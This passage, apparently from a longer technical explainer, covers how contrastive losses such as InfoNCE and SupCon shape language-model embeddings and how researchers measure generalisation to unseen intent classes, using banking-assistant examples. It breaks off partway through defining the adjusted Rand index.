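# Does contrastive fine-tuning help language model representations generalise to unseen classes, and how is the gain measured?

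## What does it mean for a language model to generalise to unseen classes?

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, or classes. Most classifiers discussed here start from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers then adjust the model with labelled examples of the classes they care about. Contrastive fine-tuning is one way to do this. The model represents each text as a vector, and the training pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The labelled examples rarely cover every class that will come up. A model generalises to unseen classes if, after being adjusted on some classes, it also produces useful vectors for classes it had no examples of.

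A bank building an assistant to answer customers' messages might collect examples of three intents (what a user's sentence asks for): reporting a lost card, asking why a top-up failed, and asking why a top-up went through and then disappeared. After launch, a customer writes "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" This is a fourth intent, linking an existing card back to the account, which had no examples in the training data. All four intents come from BANKING77, a collection of customer-service queries that Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) published in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. The new message shares the words "lost card" with a known intent but asks for nearly the opposite, so an assistant that relies on those words will explain how to block the card the customer has just found. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation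 Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the same failure with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported request for one of its known intents and gives an unrelated reply.

### From a message to a vector

An encoder is a language model used to turn text into vectors called embeddings. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for each one that depends on the words around it. Phrases and whole texts can also have embeddings. *Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence in which "London" is the title of a rock album. A good embedding of "London" there lies near the embeddings of other albums and away from those of cities. In the base version of BERT, a widely used encoder trained to fill in hidden words, each embedding has 768 numbers.

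An intent label applies to a whole sentence, so the token vectors have to be reduced to one vector, a step called pooling. This is usually done by averaging the token vectors or by taking the vector of a special marker placed at the start of the sentence. Casanueva and colleagues found averaging slightly better for BERT without fine-tuning. Slots, which are types of detail within a sentence, such as a city or a date, need no sentence vector because their labels attach to tokens. The same is true of named entity types.

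Cosine similarity is the most common measure of how close two embeddings are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and dividing it by the vectors' lengths means that only direction counts. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Some experiments use Euclidean distance instead. For vectors scaled to length one, both measures give the same nearest neighbour, because the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v).

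A read-out turns embeddings into decisions, and it is deliberately simple. Nearest neighbour gives a message the label of the closest labelled example. A prototype method averages the examples of each class and picks the class whose average is closest. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number in the embedding. K-means, which needs no labels, places k centres among the embeddings and moves them until each is at the mean of the points nearest to it.

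A developer can train a read-out on top of a frozen encoder, which gets no further training on the task, or can fine-tune the encoder first. Freezing the encoder leaves its embeddings as they were after pre-training. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, which can help or hurt performance on a new class.

### Four kinds of generalisation

The easiest kind of generalisation is to a new example of a known class, meaning a class with labelled examples in the fine-tuning data. For example, a customer might report a lost card in words that no training message used. Any ordinary test set measures this. So does one of the three Few-NERD tasks, for which Ding and colleagues split the sentences at random, so that all 66 entity types occur in both training and test data.

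Known classes can also appear in a new domain. Suppose the bank buys a smaller one whose customers report lost cards in a different style and use other product names. The intents stay the same, but the language changes. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, call this background shift and test it with two sentiment datasets that share their labels but come from different sources. They call the arrival of new classes semantic shift.

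A new class can also appear in the training data without labels. After a month, the bank's logs contain a few hundred messages about found cards, unlabelled and mixed in with everything else. If the developers fine-tune on those logs, training moves the embeddings of these messages, so the intent is new only in that it has no name. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New Intent Discovery with Pre-training and Contrastive Learning*, work in this setting. They use a contrastive loss (a training objective that raises the similarity of chosen pairs relative to others) to pull each message towards its nearest neighbours in the unlabelled data. Singhal, V P and colleagues (2023), in *INTENDD*, also work in this setting, training first on pooled text from public intent datasets and then on the dataset in which they want to find intents.

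An unseen class, in the strict sense, has no examples in the fine-tuning data, labelled or unlabelled. For example, messages about a found card would form an unseen class if the first one arrived the morning after launch. "Unseen" refers only to fine-tuning, because the pre-training text very probably included people talking about lost and found cards, and nobody can remove that exposure.

Published experiments often combine these kinds, and results vary with the kind tested. *Effectiveness of Pre-training for Few-shot Intent Classification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned BERT on public intent data, excluding the banking and credit-card domains, and tested it on BANKING77, so both the classes and the domain were new. In a variant that also trained on unlabelled text from the target dataset, accuracy rose by up to 9.2 points. The test intents in that variant are unlabelled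 new classes, so grouping both results as "unseen" would overstate what labelled data from elsewhere can do.

Entity types are hard to keep out of training because one sentence can mention entities of several types. When a training sentence contains entities of a test type, Ding and colleagues label them as non-entities. The phrases therefore stay in the training text with a wrong label, rather than being removed.

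Some unseen classes are closer to the training classes than others. A question about a found card is more like the questions the bank's developers collected than a question about mortgages is. Few-NERD has two tasks that differ in this way. In the harder one, training covers people, art, products and miscellaneous entities, and the test types are organisations and locations. In the easier one, the fine-grained test types are new, but their broad families all occur in training. The models that Ding and colleagues tested generally did better on the easier task.

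### Why a fixed list of labels hides the answer

The standard way to fine-tune a classifier is to put a final layer, or head, on top of the encoder. For an embedding h it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row for each known class, b is a vector of constants, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The bank's head has three rows. A found-card message therefore gets three probabilities, perhaps 0.9 of it on "lost card", and no input whatever can produce a fourth label. Larson and colleagues tried adding an extra output for everything out of scope, and also refusing any message whose top probability was too low. Both let an assistant decline. Neither separates found cards from mortgages.

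The embeddings may still separate unseen classes even when the classification head does not. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a head with three classes responds to at most two directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space. Two messages can therefore receive identical probabilities but lie far apart along the other 766 directions, and evaluating the encoder only by the head's output would miss that separation.

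The solution is to replace the classification head. After training IntentBERT on the known intents, Zhang and colleagues fixed the encoder and fitted a logistic regression on a handful of labelled examples of each new intent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) describe the same procedure in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* and note that it can work well even when the old and new intents share no labels. IntentBERT was trained with ordinary classification and no contrastive loss, so transfer to new classes does not require contrastive training.

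The encoder may still fail to separate lost cards from found ones, because training on three intents does not reward it for preserving a difference that none of the three depends on, and this could be such a difference.

### Three uses for the embeddings of a new class

The bank might want to classify the new intent from a few examples. An employee labels five found-card messages, and a read-out uses them to classify other messages. It might instead want to group unlabelled text, running k-means over the month's logs to find recurring requests. Or it might only want to reject messages that fit no known class and pass those customers to a person. Uppaal and colleagues identify such messages by measuring how far each message lies from its nearest neighbours among the known examples. They set the cut-off so that a high share of known messages, such as 95 per cent, will pass.

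These uses require different things of the embeddings. Rejection requires only that new messages lie away from the known ones, so it would succeed even if messages about found cards, mortgages and complaints about the weather all fell in one cluster. Grouping would fail in that case. Grouping is also the most sensitive to irrelevant differences, because messages can resemble one another in style, topic or even length, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on intent discovery, and k-means weights every direction of the space equally, whereas a logistic regression with a few labels can learn to give less weight to the directions that don't matter. An encoder may therefore do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and a gain in rejection is weak evidence of a gain in grouping.

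### The datasets

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature.

- CLINC150, also known as OOS, has 22,500 short queries to a digital assistant under 150 intents, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of them. The intents fall into ten domains of 15 each, and *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) also treats single domains, banking among them, as tasks of their own.
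- BANKING77 has 13,083 queries under 77 intents, all from banking, and some of the intents partly overlap.
- HWU64 comes from Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*: 25,716 requests to a home robot, with 64 intents in 21 domains. Their own tests used a subset of 11,036, so reported sizes vary.
- StackOverflow, in the version that *Self-Taught Convolutional Neural Networks for Short Text Clustering* (2017) describes, has 20,000 titles of programming questions under 20 tags, such as "excel" and "haskell". The tags are topics more than intents.
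- SNIPS, which *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) introduced, has only seven intents, such as playing music or booking a restaurant, but labels the slots in each query.
- ATIS holds spoken questions about air travel. Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, in *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, collected the first 1,041 around 1990 from people who spoke to a simulated system with two hidden operators; later versions are larger.
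- Few-NERD has 188,238 Wikipedia sentences with 66 fine-grained entity types in eight broad families.

Researchers usually test generalisation to unseen classes with a held-out class split, in which they remove some of a dataset's classes from training and test on those. For instance, *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) keeps 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the intents as known. *Slot Induction via Pre-trained Language Model Probing and Multi-level Contrastive Learning* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits SNIPS into five intents for training and two for testing, and ATIS into 14 and seven. The test intents in this split are always new, but their slots may not be, because a city or a date can occur under almost any intent.

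These datasets are old for the field but still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) evaluates rejection on CLINC150, StackOverflow and BANKING77. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) groups the CLINC150 queries and keeps the out-of-scope ones as a "none" class, whereas two earlier clustering studies dropped them, so two scores on CLINC150 may come from different tests.

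### Broad and task-specific contrastive training

"Contrastive training" covers two different procedures. The broad kind uses a very large number of text pairs on all sorts of subjects to produce a general sentence encoder. ConveRT, one of the encoders that Casanueva and colleagues tested, learned from 654 million pairs of a Reddit message and its reply. They call this task response selection, but it is contrastive in form because the true reply has to match its message better than other replies do. Other general encoders learn from pairs of paraphrases. None of this training uses a list of classes, so it gives the bank's old intents little or no advantage over the new ones.

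Task-specific contrastive training uses the known classes of one task. In its supervised form, two messages with the same label form a positive pair, and all that fine-tuning adds about similarity comes from the bank's three intents. Unlike the other messages, the found-card message has an intent that was absent from the training data, so the training sharpened distinctions only among other intents. *Pre-training Intent-Aware Encoders for Zero- and Few-Shot Intent Classification* (2023) is an intermediate case. It starts from a paraphrase-trained encoder and trains it further on intents from several public dialogue datasets, which raises its average score on four other intent datasets.

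Whether contrastive training helps with new classes depends on whether the training is broad or task-specific. Early evidence for broad training is favourable. With ten examples per intent on BANKING77, Casanueva and colleagues reached 83.3 per cent accuracy with fixed ConveRT embeddings and 67.6 per cent with frozen BERT. The two encoders also differ in size, design and training text, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the training objective. Task-specific training can help or hurt, depending on the test. Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the known classes, with or without a contrastive loss, made an encoder worse at rejecting text from another domain but better at rejecting new classes from the same domain.

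## How does a contrastive loss make a category cluster?

A contrastive loss measures how well an encoder matches texts that belong together. It starts from one text, the anchor, and a set of candidates. One candidate, the positive, belongs with the anchor, and the others are negatives. The loss is small when the anchor's embedding lies much closer to the positive than to any negative. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the most common form, InfoNCE:

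Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ / τ) ]

Here i is the anchor, p is the positive, and sᵢₚ is the similarity of their embeddings, usually the cosine. The sum runs over every candidate a, including the positive. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity. The fraction is a softmax, as in a classification head, but over candidate texts instead of a fixed list of classes. If five candidates are all equally similar to the anchor, the positive has a probability of one fifth and the loss is log 5, about 1.61. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

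InfoNCE allows one positive per anchor, but the bank has many messages about lost cards. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended it to the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, in which every example with the anchor's label is a positive:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

Each z is an embedding of length one, so the dot product is the cosine similarity. Training handles examples in groups called batches. The index a runs over every example in the batch except the anchor, and p runs over P(i), the set of those examples that share the anchor's label, which has |P(i)| members. The full loss is the sum of Lᵢ over all anchors.

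SupCon takes the logarithm for each positive and then averages. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Khosla and colleagues got 78.7 per cent accuracy with SupCon, but only 67.4 per cent when they averaged before taking the logarithm.

### One training step

A batch might hold six of the bank's messages, two for each intent. The encoder turns them into six embeddings, and the software scales each to length one. If the anchor is "I can't find my card anywhere", its positive is the other lost-card message and its negatives are the four messages about top-ups. The software computes the anchor's similarity to each of the other five messages, divides each similarity by the temperature, and applies the softmax. The loss for this anchor is minus the logarithm of the positive's share. The software repeats this with each of the other messages as the anchor and adds the six losses.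 It then works out how each weight in the encoder affects the total, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The training step changes the encoder's weights, and embeddings move only as a result. The encoder uses the same weights for every text, so a message about a found card also gets a new embedding, even though it was not in the batch and did not contribute to the loss. All effects on unseen classes, good or bad, come from these changes to the shared weights.

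An anchor with no partner in the batch contributes nothing to the loss. This is rare with three intents, but with 77 equally common intents and random batches of 16, about 82 per cent of anchors would have no partner. Khosla and colleagues put two altered copies of each example into the batch, which guarantees every anchor at least one partner. A developer can also use larger batches or draw several examples from each chosen class.

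### The pull on each pair

For one anchor and one positive, the logarithm of the fraction splits into two parts:

L = −sₚ/τ + log Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)

Write qₐ for the softmax share of candidate a. The derivative of the log-sum with respect to any similarity sₐ is qₐ/τ, and the positive's similarity also has the −1/τ from the other part. So the gradients on the positive and on a negative n are

∂L/∂sₚ = −(1 − qₚ)/τ  and  ∂L/∂sₙ = qₙ/τ

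Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the positive's similarity and lowers each negative's. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) points out that the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, because 1 − qₚ is the negatives' total share.

Take one positive with similarity 0.6 and one negative with similarity 0.4:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
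|---|---|---|
| exp(0.6/τ) | 403.4 | 3.32 |
| exp(0.4/τ) | 54.6 | 2.23 |
| Positive's share | 0.881 | 0.599 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.513 |
| Pull on each similarity | 1.19 | 0.80 |

When the two similarities are close, a lower temperature gives a smaller loss but a stronger pull, so losses at different temperatures are not comparable. When the similarities are far apart, the lower temperature gives the weaker pull. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the pull is 0.003 at temperature 0.1 and 0.34 at temperature 0.5, about a hundred times as much. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on cases where the two similarities are still close.

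The anchor's embedding moves along zₚ − zₙ, apart from the component that rescaling to length one removes. Anything the positive and the negative have in common cancels out. If both messages are complaints typed in a hurry, the hurry doesn't affect the step, but the difference between losing a card and failing to top up does. Over many batches, the steps add up along the features that distinguish the known intents, and a cluster forms around those features.

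With several positives, the gradient on each becomes (qₚ − 1/|P(i)|)/τ. Suppose an anchor has two positives with shares of 0.7 and 0.2. Each share has a target of one half, so the step draws the distant positive closer and pushes the near one away, although both have the right label. *SINCERE* (2023) explains this by rewriting the SupCon formula to show that when one positive is in the numerator, the others are in the denominator with the negatives. The positives therefore compete with one another, and the loss for an anchor cannot fall below log |P(i)|.

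### Temperature and hard negatives

A hard negative is one that already lies close to the anchor. If the anchor is a message about a failed top-up, a message about a top-up that went through and then disappeared might have similarity 0.4 to it, and one about a lost card 0.1. The loss pushes the harder negative away exp(0.3/τ) times as strongly as the easier one, where τ is the temperature. That is 1.8 times as strongly at temperature 0.5 and 20 times at 0.1.

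Wang and Liu analysed the loss at both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative affects the loss, and an image encoder they trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without bound, the loss pushes all negatives away equally. This version worked, but clearly worse than the ordinary loss. It became competitive when they restricted it to the hardest negatives, which is good evidence that focusing on hard negatives matters more than the exact formula.

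The best temperature depends on the task. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) tested several temperatures for training a sentence encoder, scoring each by the rank correlation between the model's sentence similarities and human ratings. The score was 86.2 at 0.05, 84.9 at 0.001 and 64.0 at 1. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (Gunel, Du and colleagues, 2020) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7 on sentence classification, and 0.3 nearly always worked best.

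Low temperatures are risky without labels, because the hardest "negative" may belong to the same category as the anchor. If two customers report a lost card in similar words, a loss that treats every other message as different will treat their messages as hard negatives for each other. Wang and Liu describe this as a dilemma between spreading embeddings evenly and tolerating similar examples. Labels resolve the dilemma for the known intents.

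### Where the positives come from

The loss is low only if positives have similar embeddings, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between them. The developer's choice of positives therefore strongly affects which differences the encoder ignores.

The mildest choice is to pair a sentence with itself. In the unsupervised version of SimCSE, the encoder processes each sentence twice with dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain internal values to zero. The zeros fall in different places each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives. Trained on a million Wikipedia sentences, this version scored 82.5 on the similarity benchmark. Replacing a word with a synonym instead gave 77.4, and deleting one word gave 75.9. When Gao and colleagues kept the zeros in the same places for both copies, the score fell to 43.6. Dropout pairs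 don't train the encoder to discard any particular content, or to bring together messages from two customers who report a lost card in different words.

Entailment pairs train the encoder to match sentences by meaning. In natural language inference datasets, annotators read a sentence and write one that must be true if it is, and another that must be false. Gao and colleagues used the true sentence as the positive and reached 84.9. Adding the false one as a hard negative raised the score to 86.2. The entailment pairs have a word overlap of only 39 per cent, against 60 per cent for a collection of duplicate questions from Quora, so the encoder can't match them by wording alone. The contradictions train it to separate sentences that share words but differ in meaning. Telling lost cards from found cards requires the same ability, though it may not carry over from inference data to banking.

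SupCon's positives are sentences with the same label, which are much more varied. One lost-card message might mention a theft, another a taxi, and a third might ask for a replacement. Because these messages share a label, the model is trained to ignore their differences. This is correct for sorting messages into the three known intents, and it is why such training can produce tight clusters from few labels.

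Without labels, a developer can guess which messages should be positive pairs. In their work on intent discovery, Zhang and colleagues pair each message with one drawn from its nearest neighbours. They replace a few tokens at random in both messages and recompute the neighbours every few passes through the data. When some messages have labels, they also treat same-label pairs as positives. The guesses can only be as good as the embeddings used to find the neighbours. If a found-card message has lost-card messages as its neighbours, training will reinforce the error, so it makes sense that they first train the encoder on public intent data.

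For slots and entity types, the contrastive loss compares tokens or phrases. *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (2024) describes CONTaiNER, a method that draws together tokens of the same entity type and separates tokens of different types. CONTaiNER represents each word by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution rather than a single vector. It compares two distributions using the KL divergence, a measure of how much they differ, as *Few-Shot Nested Named Entity Recognition* (2022) explains. *Hybrid Multi-stage Decoding for Few-shot NER with Entity-aware Contrastive Learning* (2024) works with whole phrases. It takes the largest value in each dimension across a phrase's tokens and applies a supervised contrastive loss to the result.

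A model can also learn similar information without pairs. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) rewarded a language model for predicting any word from a set of synonyms, and its embeddings improved on three of four clustering tasks.

### What cross-entropy does to the same embeddings

Ordinary classification also produces clusters, by a less direct route. The cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the head gives to the correct class y. If w(c) is the head's row of weights for class c, the gradient on an embedding h is

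∂L/∂h = Σ p(c) w(c) − w(y)

with the sum over all classes c. A training step therefore moves h towards the row for its own class and away from the rows of other classes that currently get high probability. Two lost-card messages never appear together in this loss. They end up close because both move towards the same row of weights.

Two lost-card embeddings can differ in any direction that the head does not use without changing the cross-entropy loss, but every such difference lowers their cosine similarity and so raises the SupCon loss. This suggests that SupCon will cluster a known class more tightly than cross-entropy does in the same amount of training.

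SupCon alone leaves the developer with embeddings and no classifier. Khosla and colleagues train a linear classifier afterwards on the frozen encoder. Gunel and colleagues train everything at once, with a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = (1 − λ) L(cross-entropy) + λ L(SupCon)

"Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning" combines a contrastive loss with cross-entropy to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT. The contrastive loss is applied to the embedding of the marker at the start of the text. Of the contrastive weights λ tried, from 0.1 to 1, 0.9 nearly always worked best. The contrastive loss counts for even more than this weight suggests, because the paper's formulas sum it over the batch but average the cross-entropy. The combination helped most when labels were scarce, and it also transferred better to a related sentiment task. The paper's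 tasks have only two or three classes, so a batch of 16 has plenty of positives, but it would not on an intent dataset with many more classes.

Zhang and colleagues' work on few-shot intent detection also adds a contrastive loss to cross-entropy, but to loosen the known classes rather than tighten them. Its positives are dropout copies of the same message, so every other message in the batch counts as a negative, including those with the same intent. The cross-entropy loss pulls messages with the same intent together, while the contrastive loss pushes individual messages apart. Both methods are called contrastive fine-tuning despite this difference.

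### Alignment, uniformity and isotropy

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the standard description of what InfoNCE does to an embedding space. They measure two properties. In the version most often used, where f(x) is an embedding of length one and the averages run over pairs, these are

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² over positive pairs
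uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. Alignment is zero when positives coincide. Uniformity is zero when all embeddings sit at one point, and it falls as they spread over the sphere. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE minus the logarithm of that number approaches a sum of two terms, one minimised by perfect alignment and the other by a perfectly even spread. An encoder can't achieve both exactly on a finite dataset.

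That theorem assumes that negatives are random texts. SupCon pulls messages of the same intent together, so the classes spread out rather than the individual messages. An even spread over a 768-dimensional sphere has a uniformity of about −4. If the bank's three intents each shrink to a single point and those points lie as far apart as possible, the uniformity is −1.1. With 77 intents it would be −3.5. A value well above −4 therefore doesn't indicate a bad encoder if the developer wanted a few tight clusters.

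Gao and colleagues measured both alignment and uniformity. Before fine-tuning, BERT's embeddings had good alignment but poor uniformity, because they all lay in a narrow cone. Unsupervised SimCSE spread them out while keeping alignment steady, and adding labelled entailment pairs then improved alignment. Gao and colleagues also tested methods that apply a mathematical transformation to finished embeddings to distribute them more evenly. These methods spread the embeddings even further, but they damaged alignment and lowered accuracy when a classifier used the embeddings for other tasks.

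Isotropy is a related measure of how evenly embeddings spread over all directions. Zhang and colleagues compute it as

I(V) = min Z(c, V) / max Z(c, V), with Z(c, V) = Σᵢ exp(c · vᵢ)

Each row of V is an embedding vᵢ with the average embedding subtracted. Z is the partition function, which is large if many embeddings point far along the direction c. The minimum and maximum are taken over the unit eigenvectors of VᵀV, which are the main axes of the cloud of embeddings. An isotropy of 1 means that the cloud has the same Z along every main axis. For example, the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have Z = 9.52 along the horizontal axis and 5.09 along the vertical axis, so their isotropy is 5.09/9.52 = 0.53.

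The measure depends on the scale of the vectors, which is a weakness when comparing encoders. Halving all four vectors leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged but raises its isotropy from 0.53 to 0.84. Subtracting the average also removes the direction that all the embeddings share, which hides the narrow cone. An encoder can therefore score close to 1 here and still be badly uneven by the measurements of Gao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on intents lowers isotropy, and their dropout-based loss is meant to counteract this.

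### Classes that shrink to a point

Training pulls same-label examples together for as long as any distance remains between them. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved where this ends. SupCon reaches its minimum exactly when all examples of a class share one embedding and the class points form a regular simplex. This is the arrangement of equally distant points that gives an equilateral triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Formally, the points have equal length, every pair has the same dot product, and they add up to zero. For K points of length one with pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives

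c = −1/(K − 1)

The bank's three intents would lie 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. With 77 intents, the cosine would be −0.013, so the classes would be almost at right angles.

The proof assumes that all classes have the same number of examples, that the space has at least K − 1 dimensions, and that the encoder can place any text anywhere. BERT's 768 dimensions are more than enough for any of the intent datasets, but the other two assumptions are simplifications. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for a closely related supervised loss.

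Graf and colleagues also proved that cross-entropy has the same optimum if the embeddings have limited length, with each row of head weights pointing at its class's corner of the simplex. Any difference in results must come from how training proceeds and how close it gets to the optimum. When they trained image classifiers with both losses, SupCon's embeddings came closer to the simplex and formed tighter classes. SupCon also took disproportionately longer to fit deliberately scrambled labels, possibly because a wrong label disturbs every pair that includes the example. These networks trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. A pre-trained language model fine-tuned briefly will probably stop well before full collapse.

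The simplex does not preserve how the classes relate to one another. The bank's two top-up intents are more similar to each other than to lost cards, but at the optimum all three are equally far apart, and all messages within an intent have the same representation. The theorem covers only the training examples, so it does not determine where a found-card message would land. However, the loss of detail within classes is the main theoretical reason to doubt that tight clusters help with new classes.

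In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that collapse can be prevented by mixing SupCon with a self-supervised loss whose positives are copies of the same example. For embeddings of length one, they show that the average variance within classes and the variance between class centres add up to at most 1, so more spread within classes limits the separation between them. They also derived how large the self-supervised share of the loss must be to prevent collapse. With ten classes and many examples in each, it must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at 0.9, while lower temperatures need far less.

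In their experiments on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at temperature 0.1, the within-class variance was 0.014 with SupCon alone, 0.133 with an even mixture of SupCon and self-supervision, and 0.830 with self-supervision alone. The even mixture transferred best to other image tasks on average.

### The projection head

Another way to protect detail is to apply the loss to something other than the embeddings that the developer will use. Khosla and colleagues do this with a projection head, a small network on top of the encoder. The head turns the encoder's 2,048-number output into 128 numbers, and they compute the loss on those. After training, they discard the head and use the encoder's output.

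For images, discarding the projection head has a large benefit, even though the loss never acted directly on the layer below it. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), a linear classifier was over 10 percentage points more accurate on the layer before the head than on the layer after it. The paper's explanation is that the loss removes information. Its positives are altered copies of one picture, so the head's output has to be the same whatever the alteration, while the layer below can retain information about the alteration. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) likewise suggests viewing the head as a buffer that takes on the distortion.

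*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of linear networks in which training makes the weights on different features more unequal from layer to layer, so lower layers are less specialised. A feature that is of little use in the contrastive task may therefore be weak after the projection head but still usable before it. If that holds for text, the difference between lost and found cards could survive below the head. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) still calls the understanding of these heads "quite limited".

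The evidence from text is weaker. Gao and colleagues' unsupervised SimCSE scored 82.5 with a projection head used only in training, 81.7 with the head kept afterwards and 80.9 with no head. With entailment pairs, removing the head after training gave no advantage, scoring 85.8 against 86.2 for both alternatives. These scores measure similarity, not performance on new classes. Gunel and colleagues use no projection head, so their loss pushes directly towards collapse in the encoder's output, the same vectors that a read-out for new classes would have to use.

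## How is a gain on unseen classes measured, and against what?

It takes an experiment to tell whether tight clusters help or harm generalisation to new classes. The usual experiment uses a held-out class split and has six steps.

1. Divide the classes, not the messages, into training, validation and test sets. Mesgar, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Details*, put 50 CLINC150 intents in each set, and split BANKING77 into 25, 25 and 27.
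2. Fine-tune the encoder on labelled messages from the training classes. Use the validation classes to choose the settings and decide when to stop.
3. Freeze the encoder and remove any head that training added.
4. Compute embeddings for messages from the test classes and apply a read-out.
5. Score the read-out's decisions against the true labels.
6. Apply the same read-out to the same messages using the encoder as it was before fine-tuning, and compare the scores.

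A score on new classes is hard to interpret without a score for the same model before fine-tuning. Mesgar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the training intents and classified messages from the test intents by nearest neighbour, with five labelled examples per intent. Average accuracy over four datasets was about 65 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for frozen BERT using the same classification method, a gain of about 22 points. They averaged over five random divisions of the intents into training and test sets, because the result also depends on which intents are in the test set.

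### Episodes

Few-shot tests usually consist of C-way K-shot episodes. For each episode, the tester randomly draws C of the test classes and K labelled examples of each, which form the support set. The read-out then assigns each query, a further message, to one of the C classes. The score is the average accuracy over many episodes. Mesgar and colleagues used 600. Random guessing is right 1/C of the time, or 20 per cent with five classes, and their random baseline scored 20.2 and 19.7 per cent.

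An assistant in use has to choose among far more than five intents, which makes errors more likely. Suppose a classifier scores the correct intent above any given wrong one 95 per cent of the time, and that these comparisons are independent. Accuracy is then 95 per cent with two intents, 81 per cent with five (0.95⁴) and 26 per cent with the 27 test intents of BANKING77 (0.95²⁶). Real comparisons are not independent, but the estimate can be close. Dopierre, Gravier and Logerais (2021), in *A Neural Few-Shot Text Classification Reality Check*, tested a simple classifier on a 54-intent version of the home-robot data. It scored 94.3 per cent with two intents and 79.8 per cent with five, close to the 79.1 per cent that this calculation predicts from the two-intent score.

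*Dynamic Semantic Matching and Aggregation Network for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2020) calls episodes impractical for this reason, and adds a test that classifies each message once among all the intents. *Prompt Learning With Knowledge Memorizing Prototypes For Generalized Few-Shot Intent Detection* (2023) uses both formats. On SNIPS, it runs 1,000 four-way episodes and then a single round over all unlabelled samples, which it describes as "more challenging and realistic".

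Some methods also train in episodes, to match the test. This wastes data, because each query is compared only with the support examples. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning* (2020) considers a batch of 20 classes, each with five support examples and 15 queries. Comparing every example with every other would give over 150 per cent more positive and negative pairs. Mesgar and colleagues found little difference between training with and without episodes for encoders that compare messages by cosine similarity, when each new intent had five examples.

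### Scoring a grouping

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so the tester must decide which cluster represents which class. Clustering accuracy uses the one-to-one matching m that makes the most sentences correct:

ACC = (1/n) maxₘ Σᵢ 1[m(cluster of i) = class of i]

The bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all. Suppose a read-out divides 12 sentences from three classes as follows:

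| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best matching assigns cluster 1 to A, cluster 2 to B and cluster 3 to C. Under this matching, 10 of the 12 sentences are correct, an accuracy of 0.83.

The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, needs no matching because it counts pairs of sentences. Of the 66 possible pairs, 18 share a class, 22 share a cluster and 14 share both. If the sentences were shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes, 18 × 22 / 66 = 6 pairs would share both on average. The index compares the excess over chance with the largest excess allowed for:

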